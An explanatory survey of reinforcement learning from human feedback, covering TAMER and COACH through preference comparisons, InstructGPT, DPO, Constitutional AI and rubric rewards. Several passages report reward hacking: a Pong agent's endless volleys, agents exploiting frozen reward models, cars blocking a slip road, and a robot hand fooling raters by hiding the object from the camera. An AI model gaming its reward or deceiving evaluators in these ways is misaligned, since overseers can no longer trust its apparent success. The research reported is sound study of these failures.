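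TAMER learned three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. To show why, the researchers used a rapid burst of presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying, so the single press pulled that prediction below the one for driving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any reward makes the action more likely.

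The only trainer in this comparison was a co-author who knew how COACH worked, so the results show what a skilled person can do with the method but little about how the general public would do. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can learn poor behaviour whether the trainer's feedback signals the reward, the correct action or the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for all three kinds of feedback.

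Another way to read the signals is as votes that may be mistaken. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe Advise, a method that assumes the trainer is right with some probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, its probability of being correct is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

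With C = 0.8, one more "right" than "wrong" gives a probability of 80%, and two more give 94%, so a single mistaken label has little effect on an action with a good record. But the formula does not correct for a trainer who misunderstands the task.

### Who can train this way, and what

Neural networks later extended both methods to richer inputs. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling. After 15 minutes of training, every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. This was a modest standard because each trainer had played only two full games, but it shows that people can train an agent to play better than they have played themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applied COACH to raw images from the game Minecraft.

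In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) liken such a trainer to a sports coach who cannot perform at the athlete's level. The comparison slightly overstates what the trainer can do. A coach can watch a recording and explain what went wrong, but a TAMER trainer has to react within about a second and can only signal "good" or "bad".

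Live signals therefore suit short tasks, such as placing a piece in Tetris, in which the trainer knows what each step will lead to and can spot a bad one immediately. They do not suit a code edit that causes a failure the following week, because the trainer sees nothing wrong at the time, and adjusting for reaction time cannot fix that. The method also requires someone to watch the agent while it learns, which is tolerable for 15 minutes of Bowling but not for the thousands of games that the best Tetris programs needed. Researchers later reduced the time people had to spend by asking them to compare short recorded clips, and ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings of whole answers from people who are already using the product.

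Step-by-step signals are still useful when people supply them for a limited period and another reward defines the task. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) replaces "good" and "bad" with directions such as "more to the left". A network learns to predict these directions, then nudges the agent's actions during part of its training so that it finds the environment's rare rewards sooner. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 of these labels cut the number of training steps by about a third. Good-or-bad scores needed five times as many labels for the same gain, and almost ten times as many for steering a four-legged robot.

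Software supplied the labels in these comparisons, and human trainers would probably give wrong directions more often. Schiavi and colleagues did use human feedback to train a navigation policy, and then ran it on a real robot. For navigation, demonstrations still needed fewer labels (50 to 100) than directional feedback did (350 to 500).

The same network can adjust the actions of a finished policy when the surroundings or the user's wishes change. It corrects each action just before the robot carries it out, without changing the policy itself.

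## Comparing short clips of behaviour in games and simulated robots

An agent may need thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game, far too long for a human trainer to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed people pairs of recorded clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers, and the agent learned from the model's scores without anyone watching. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

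### What the method keeps and what it changes

Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Their method takes its overall plan from inverse reinforcement learning, inferring a reward from a person's choices and then training a policy on it. The person only has to judge the agent's behaviour, as in TAMER and COACH.

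A rater compares two clips and says which shows better behaviour, while a TAMER trainer must react to single actions immediately. The agent doesn't wait for the rater, so she can answer an hour later. A COACH agent learns only when its trainer is giving signals, but this agent continues learning from the reward model's predictions after the rater stops.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from comparisons to two 2011 papers, in which Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues introduced *preference-based reinforcement learning*. In later work by Akrour's group, people compared whole runs on small tasks, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with a neural network and had people compare short clips instead of whole runs. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, but because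 the clips were so short, this took less than ten times as much human time.

### The loop

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and software records what it does.
2. The software cuts many pairs of clips from the recordings. It selects the pairs on which an *ensemble*, here three reward models trained on different samples of the answers, disagrees most.
3. A person watches both clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The software discards the "can't tell" answers.
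4. The software retrains the reward models on the answers collected so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward, using the average of the three models' predictions after rescaling them.
6. The new policy produces new recordings, and the cycle continues.

These steps run in parallel, so a slow rater delays corrections to the reward model but doesn't stop the agent from practising. The first clips come from a policy that acts at random. In the Atari experiments, raters compared 500 pairs of these clips at the start and then received new pairs less often as training went on. The rate had halved after 5 million steps and fallen to about one eleventh of its initial level after 50 million. The Atari reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave more weight to the agent's recent behaviour.

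### Turning choices into rewards

The reward model assigns a number to every step. Let R(A) be the sum of these numbers over clip A, and R(B) the sum over clip B. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952, converts the two sums into the probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If the rewards in the first clip sum to 2 and those in the second sum to 1, the chance of preferring the first clip is e² / (e² + e) = 0.73. Chess players use a similar calculation to convert a gap in Elo ratings into one player's chance of winning.

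The loss measures how badly the model predicted the answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \bigl[\mu \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu) \ln P(B \succ A)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all comparisons, and μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if she chose B and ½ for a tie. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if she chooses A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if she chooses B. Training reduces the total, so an unexpected answer changes the model more than an expected one. The loss for a tie is 0.81 here and would be lowest, at 0.69, if the two sums were equal.

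People don't mark which moment decided their choice, so a single answer can also raise the predicted reward for something irrelevant, such as the background. Over many pairs, backgrounds appear in both preferred and rejected clips, while shot-down enemy ships keep appearing in the preferred ones.

Raters also sometimes press the wrong key. If the sums differ by 10 and the rater accidentally picks the clip with the lower sum, the plain formula gives that answer a loss of 10, enough to outweigh many correct answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which changes the probability to 0.9P + 0.05 and caps the loss for any one answer at about 3.

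The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises both totals equally, because the clips are the same length, and leaves the probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of reward. In the virtual dog experiments, trainers who praised more than they punished made it possible for the dog to accumulate reward by walking in circles. Here the software sets the overall level by rescaling the predicted rewards to average zero, although an inaccurate reward model can still give a particular loop too much reward.

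Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons helped by training the reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. A computer generated both kinds of label, so the test didn't measure how consistently people can score clips. They report separately that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

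Clip length matters too. On the robot tasks, performance differed greatly when the researchers used single frames instead of clips, and matching the earlier results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful to the model per clip but less useful per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but above a certain length, viewing time grew in proportion to the clip. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this happened.

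### Choosing which clips to show

If the three reward models estimate the chance that the rater prefers the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, any clear answer will be strong evidence against at least one of them. If all three estimate 0.5, they rate the clips about equally good, and the answer will be close to random. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a common alternative, average entropy, favours these uninformative pairs, which are also the hardest for people to answer.

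Selecting by disagreement has had mixed results, though it is sensible in theory. In tests by Christiano and colleagues, it led to worse performance than random selection on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues dropped it in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) because it slowed training and brought no improvement. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests that the method can fail because the models often disagree most about behaviour that the current policy rarely shows, so the answers contribute little to what the agent is learning. It proposes asking about the current policy's behaviour instead. Kaufmann and colleagues find that selecting by uncertainty often beats random choice, but regard the best criterion as an open question.

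Another option is to let the rater choose which clips to compare. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that groups similar clips. The rater picks two groups and says which is better, and the software turns her answer into several pairwise comparisons. They point out that a rater who answers only obvious questions, such as whether standing is better than lying on the ground, may teach a robot to stand still, so she also has to compare crawling forward with lying still.

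Across six simulated tasks, with software standing in for the rater, the interactive version raised the normalised final return by 69% over ordinary pairs. This somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the simulated rater used the true returns to decide what to compare and supplied 690 preferences on average, against 400 for pairs. When Kompatscher and colleagues limited the number of preferences, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The gain in speed is better supported, since experts who used the real interface supplied 87% more preferences than they did with pairs.

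### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its success. They also covered the score on the Atari screen and stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when a game had ended, because such signals reveal something about the goal.

The raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and, for Atari, played the game for five minutes before rating. They were asked to pick the clip in which better things happen and to ignore how the agent had got into that situation. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

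On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. The researchers also tested *synthetic labels*, which are answers that software computes from the hidden true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as synthetic ones, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. This was because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which was a useful intermediate goal. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success.

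Seven Atari games were harder. Raters answered 5,500 questions per game, and the results varied:

- In Pong and BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to those trained on the game's score.
- In Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents trained on synthetic labels eventually got near that level but learned more slowly. With human labels, the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.
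- In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on synthetic labels improved substantially but never caught up.
- In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences between the results for human and synthetic labels mean little. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of questions further.

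The researchers then taught behaviour that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results are weaker evidence of what untrained raters can teach.

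According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflipping robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, which worked but produced a less elegant flip than the one learned from human feedback.

### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues set out to fix two weaknesses of comparisons. A rater provides only a few hundred bits of information an hour, and can only compare what the agent has already done. If an agent never finds the first key in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the rater has no clip of it doing so to prefer.

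Ibarz and colleagues therefore added demonstrations. For each of nine Atari games, they reused recordings from earlier research of an expert playing it three to nine times. They first trained the policy to imitate the expert. Raters then compared clips of the imitating agent, and the loop continued as before. The demonstrations stayed in the agent's training data throughout. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, and shorter schedules used as few as 1,133. Most runs used synthetic labels instead of human raters.

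In some runs, the software also created comparisons without asking anyone, by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and labelling the expert's as better. The table shows average scores for these runs with the full schedule, beside the scores of the expert and of the same learning algorithm trained on the game's own score.

| Game | Expert player | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
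|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Imitation alone does badly on most Atari games. Ibarz and colleagues report that adding comparisons improved on it in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. The only exception they name in their detailed results is Private Eye, where comparisons made performance much worse unless the software added its automatic comparisons with the expert.

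Adding demonstrations to comparisons helped most in games that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents trained with 6,800 comparisons alone. Even a single recorded game often improved performance significantly, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

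Weak demonstrations could hurt performance. The Enduro expert played fairly poorly, and agents trained without the recordings did better. In Breakout, the expert never used the winning trick, tunnelling behind the wall, so automatic comparisons that favoured the expert's clips misled the agent. Yet comparisons also let an agent outperform its demonstrator. The Pong expert lost by eight points on average and the agent won by 19, which perfect imitation could not have achieved.

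A comparison records which of two clips is better, but not by how much. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 in the same way that it loses to one worth 100, so the model needs other clips that fall in between to learn the size of the gap. Seaquest shows this limitation. The player's submarine earns far more by rescuing divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting, but the agent didn't learn to surface and kept shooting.

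### Raters who tried to help

Agents trained on contractors' labels did better than those trained on synthetic labels only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' answers were mistakes. To see how much this mattered, Ibarz and colleagues added errors to synthetic labels at similar rates. The errors hardly reduced performance in most games, but they did in Montezuma's Revenge.

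The rest of the gap came from what the raters chose to reward. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. These raters were trying to guide the agent towards good play, as the contractors had done successfully with Enduro, but their hints left it stuck in repetitive behaviour.

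Such answers are wrong only by the standard of the game's score. A rater whose goal was to keep the character alive would have answered the same way. A comparison doesn't show whether the rater is stating the goal or giving a hint about how to reach it, and the reward model treats both as the goal.

### Why the comparisons have to continue

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, so the reward model learned nothing after that. The Pong agent sometimes exploited this learned reward, a problem known as reward hacking. It learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and kept up endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

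Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain how this happens. After feedback stops, the agent keeps exploring and reaches situations for which the reward model has no feedback. The reward model overestimates the reward in some of these situations, and training pushes the policy towards them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem statistically. Training the policy changes the distribution of behaviour, so a reward model that was accurate on the behaviour it learned from may be inaccurate on the behaviour the policy now produces.

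One new comparison can correct a large error. Suppose the model gives a clip of an endless volley a total reward of 4 and a clip of winning play a total of 1. It then predicts a 95% chance that a rater will prefer the volley. If a rater picks the winning play, the loss under the plain formula is 3.05, and retraining will lower the volley's reward sharply. But early clips come from an agent that can barely return the ball, so no pair contains a long volley until the policy has learned to produce one.

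In a harder test of whether feedback can ever stop, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing comparisons. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed. This had not happened when the first agent trained with the same reward model, probably because comparisons corrected each loophole as that agent began to use it, whereas the new agent found loopholes that had not been corrected.

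A second cause is that a judgement on a 1.7-second clip doesn't show exactly when the valuable event occurred, so the model may also reward the moments around it. Ibarz and colleagues suspect that some agents learned to exploit this imprecise timing by collecting the reward without completing the event.

They found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With continuing comparisons, an agent's score sometimes dropped while its predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but the drop was temporary. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of language models, repeated rounds of new feedback and retraining also tended to reduce the problem, although each round helped less than the last. Policies carried over from one round to the next often failed to recover from early reward hacking, and restarting from the original policy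 was more reliable.

Continuing to collect feedback does not always improve performance. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested a version of the 2017 method, with simulated raters, on four tasks known to provoke reward hacking. As comparisons accumulated, performance on some tasks fluctuated or got worse, because a small change in the reward model could greatly change the policy. The researchers could see this because they knew the true reward, but a team that didn't know it might stop training when the policy was performing badly.

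An alternative is to start from a hand-written reward and use comparisons to repair it. In one task, the reward is the average speed of traffic, and the self-driving cars learn to block a motorway slip road so that nobody can merge and slow the traffic down. Raters compare such runs with runs by a reference policy, which in this task is cloned from a few human driving demonstrations. The method then lowers the reward mainly for the steps that the original reward had scored too highly. Within the number of comparisons tested, this matched or beat learning a reward from scratch on all four tasks, and on most of them it improved faster.

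None of these methods can correct an error that raters can't see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters approved. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the raters judge depth.

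In a deployed system, a frozen reward model is more dangerous if engineers keep training the policy against it. Doing so recreates the conditions of the experiment with frozen models, so raters will need to compare samples of the new policy's behaviour. If engineers leave the policy unchanged, it can't learn to exploit the reward model's errors, though it may still meet situations that the raters never judged.

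## Demonstrations followed by comparisons in language assistants

In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent first imitated an expert and then improved through comparisons. OpenAI used the same order to turn GPT-3, a model that continues text, into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies a method developed for summarising text to almost anything a customer might type.

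GPT-3 learned to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in text from the internet, which is a different task from helping a user. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, it sometimes continued with four multiple-choice options, as an exam paper might. InstructGPT explained what the list was for, though not quite correctly.

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. In InstructGPT's training, each episode consisted of one *prompt* (the user's request), one answer and one score for the whole answer.

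### Three stages, forty labellers

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors, called labellers, wrote good answers to prompts. Engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a step known as *supervised fine-tuning*. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. Labellers had written most of them, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions.
2. **Comparisons.** For another 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, labellers ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. Engineers trained a reward model on the rankings with the same Bradley-Terry loss as in the Atari work.
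3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the PPO algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. No person judged anything at this stage.

Ranking uses a labeller's time efficiently because each ranking produces many comparisons. Four ranked answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. These comparisons overlap, since each answer appears in several pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

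About 40 labellers did the work, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers about sensitive text and rankings. Their instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted, labellers were to put helpfulness first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues consider InstructGPT's greatest limitation to be that it usually follows instructions even when the result could do harm. When they told it to write something toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

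### A penalty for leaving the starting model

In the third stage, the policy could have learned to exploit the reward model's errors, as the Pong agent did with its endless volleys. The training objective therefore includes a penalty:

$$E\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E\bigl[\log \pi(x_{\text{pre}})\bigr]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and r is the reward model's score. The policy in training is π, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fixed model from the first stage. The logarithm is positive when π is more likely than $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ to give the answer. Its average over the policy's own answers is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

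If the starting model gives an answer once in 1,000 tries and the new policy gives it half the time, the answer has become 500 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.2, so with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.62 points from the reward each time the policy gives that answer. The shift raises the net reward only if the reward model scores the answer well above the alternatives.

According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty offers little protection against reward errors on ordinary answers. For example, InstructGPT often hedged when a plain reply would do. When it was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict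 this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers, whom they had told to reward humility, preferred hedged answers. If the starting model already hedges fairly often, the policy can hedge more without moving far from it.

The γ term rewards the policy for staying good at predicting its original training text, $x_{\text{pre}}$. Without this term, InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's ability in reading comprehension and translation. Increasing β instead of adding this term lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the lost ability.

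### How much the comparisons added

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers then chose between answers from InstructGPT and from other versions of GPT-3, all with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers):

| InstructGPT compared with | Judgements in InstructGPT's favour |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples added to the prompt | 71% |
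| GPT-3 trained on the demonstrations only | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 4 points. Labellers preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

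The third row of the table matters most for the history of the method because it compares the finished model with the model from the first stage. Adding comparisons clearly improved on imitation alone, but it also involved more prompts and more human work. The 73% therefore does not show that a comparison improves a model more than a demonstration that takes the same time.

All these figures measure labellers' preferences, and labellers often disagreed. Two labellers made the same choice 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen between two answers at random. A reward model predicted the choices of the labellers it had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, roughly as well as another labeller would have. To save money, the researchers had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so they could not tell from the data which prompts people disagreed about.

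The extra training was cheap. It took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing for the largest model, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, or less than 2%.

### Comparisons without a reward model

The third stage is the hardest to run because engineers must keep several large models working together while one of them generates new text. Rafailov and colleagues developed *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO starts from the penalised objective without the γ term.

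For a single prompt, write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model and define a new policy that takes the starting model's probabilities and increases them for answers with a high reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

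Putting this expression for r into the penalised objective, for any policy π, turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. π\* is therefore the optimal policy for the third stage. Computing it directly from its definition is infeasible, because Z is a sum over every possible answer.

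However, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains contains probabilities that a language model can compute. Training therefore replaces π\* with the policy π and minimises, over all comparisons of a preferred answer $y_w$ with a rejected answer $y_l$,

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

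where σ again maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose there are two possible answers with rewards 1 and 0, the starting model gives each half the time, and β is 1. The best policy then gives the better answer e/(e + 1) = 73% of the time. The difference in reward can be recovered from these probabilities, since log(0.73/0.5) − log(0.27/0.5) = 0.38 + 0.62 = 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy would give the better answer more than 99.99% of the time.

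Cai and colleagues used nearly the same loss for takeovers in simulated driving, but without the starting model. In tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarising and answering in a single turn.

### When the comparisons stop at the starting model

In the standard recipe for DPO, people compare answers from the starting model only once, before training begins. These early comparisons hardly cover the new kinds of answers the policy learns to give, as was also the case in the Atari games.

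The loss can even drive the policy towards such answers. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred and rejected answers 20% of the time each, and after some training gives them 10% and 1% of the time. The preferred answer is now more likely relative to the rejected one, so with β = 0.1 the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.58. But both answers have become rarer, and 29 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared.

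With a separate reward model, the policy keeps producing new answers during training and receives a score for each. The scores may be wrong, but engineers can see which answers score highly and send them to labellers. InstructGPT had only slightly more human judgement to draw on, because most of its comparisons also involved answers from models trained on demonstrations alone. Ouyang and colleagues collected some comparisons of answers from later versions, and they note that the second and third stages can alternate indefinitely.

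Engineers can repeat DPO in the same way, by having people compare new pairs of answers from the current policy. This supplies the missing judgements but gives up part of the saving. Many users of DPO instead reuse public comparisons of another model's answers. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the starting model to imitate the preferred answers in the data, which reduces the mismatch between it and the model that produced them.

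### A model that applies written principles

InstructGPT's labellers were already applying written rules. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, gave about ten such rules to a language model at Anthropic and let it do the labelling for harmlessness. They began with an assistant that human comparisons had trained only to be helpful, and proceeded as follows:

1. The assistant answers a prompt that people wrote to provoke harmful behaviour, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
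2. The same assistant criticises its answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. This can happen several times, with a principle drawn at random each time.
3. Engineers train a model to imitate the final rewrites, which take the place of human demonstrations.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle.
5. Engineers mix these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture and continue with reinforcement learning.

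Labellers had rewarded an earlier assistant for evading harmful requests, and it became so evasive that after one objectionable question it could evade everything else in the conversation. The researchers wanted to fix this with a new assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why.

Human judges found it less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harmlessness. The test somewhat favoured it, because the judges were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the older assistants had been trained on labels that rewarded evasion. Part of the gain therefore comes from a better rule, and human labellers using the same rule might have achieved some of it too.

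A written rule is easy to change. Under the older method, a new aim meant collecting tens of thousands of new labels. Ten principles are also easy to read, while nobody can read that many labels and summarise what a model learns from them. But a badly worded principle affects every label that depends on it, whereas a labeller's mistake affects only one. Bai and colleagues also warn that automated labelling can obscure how decisions are made, and that it works only if the supervising model is capable enough and is aligned with its developers' aims.

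People still wrote the principles and the provocative prompts, compared answers for helpfulness, and judged the finished assistant. They influenced each harmlessness label only indirectly, and they would have to inspect samples of the model's choices to find out whether it applied a principle as they meant it. Bai and colleagues chose the ten principles ad hoc for research and thought that a wider group of people should develop them for real use.

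### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks don't require people to compare answers. If a maths problem has a known solution, a program can check the model's result and give a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it can run tests. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The reward is an outcome label from software, and people write the problems, solutions and tests.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that correctness alone does not determine what to reward or by how much. A developer may also want answers to be consistent, short or in a certain style, and the paper cites 2026 work by Microsoft's AI team and Xiaomi on this point.

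For open-ended requests, developers increasingly use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model checks one at a time. A rubric for an email declining an invitation might give 3 points for a clear refusal, 2 for politeness and 1 for staying under 100 words. A clear and polite email of 150 words would earn 5 out of 6. People write rubrics, as they do Anthropic's principles, but each rubric applies to a particular request. The accuracy of the score depends on how well the model checks the criteria.

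*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers no program can check. It cites results in which models learned to follow instructions better from rubrics than from preferences, but adds that direct comparisons in expert fields have been rare because the same experts seldom provide both kinds of judgement on the same tasks.

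Developers can also combine rubrics with recorded preferences. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each prompt, and a second model, the judge, uses it to choose between two answers. Both models receive a reward when the choice matches a recorded preference. Once trained, the judge can score far more answers than people could compare.

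### The division of labour in 2026

Laboratories now publish less about their training than OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but their documents show that they still use all the older kinds of input alongside the newer ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes paid workers who select preferences. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give more detail on data sources.

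| Model | Work by people | Data made by models | Data from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing | Synthetic data from other models | Not listed among the main sources |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Preference data in reinforcement learning, of unspecified origin | Synthetic data, some of it from unreleased Anthropic models | Feedback buttons, and chats and coding sessions with permission |
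| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Examples of office and other knowledge work, made with experienced professionals | Synthetic data for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, among other aims | ChatGPT and Codex use, subject to opt-outs |

The preference data for Opus 5 may come from people, models or both. The professionals' work for Astra may consist of demonstrations, tasks with grading criteria, or something else. Neither training summary gives the amount of each input or its effect on the finished model. OpenAI says its improvements to Astra's alignment range from the choice of text for initial training to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning, but it does not specify what kind of judge does the grading. Anthropic still trains towards a written constitution, as it states for Sonnet 5.

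These documents and the research papers suggest a rough division of labour. Demonstrations, written by people or models, give the model being trained a starting point. Programs check maths and code, and models apply principles and rubrics to large numbers of open-ended answers. Human comparisons remain useful for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tone, presentation and overall helpfulness, and for teaching a model to judge those qualities in people's place.

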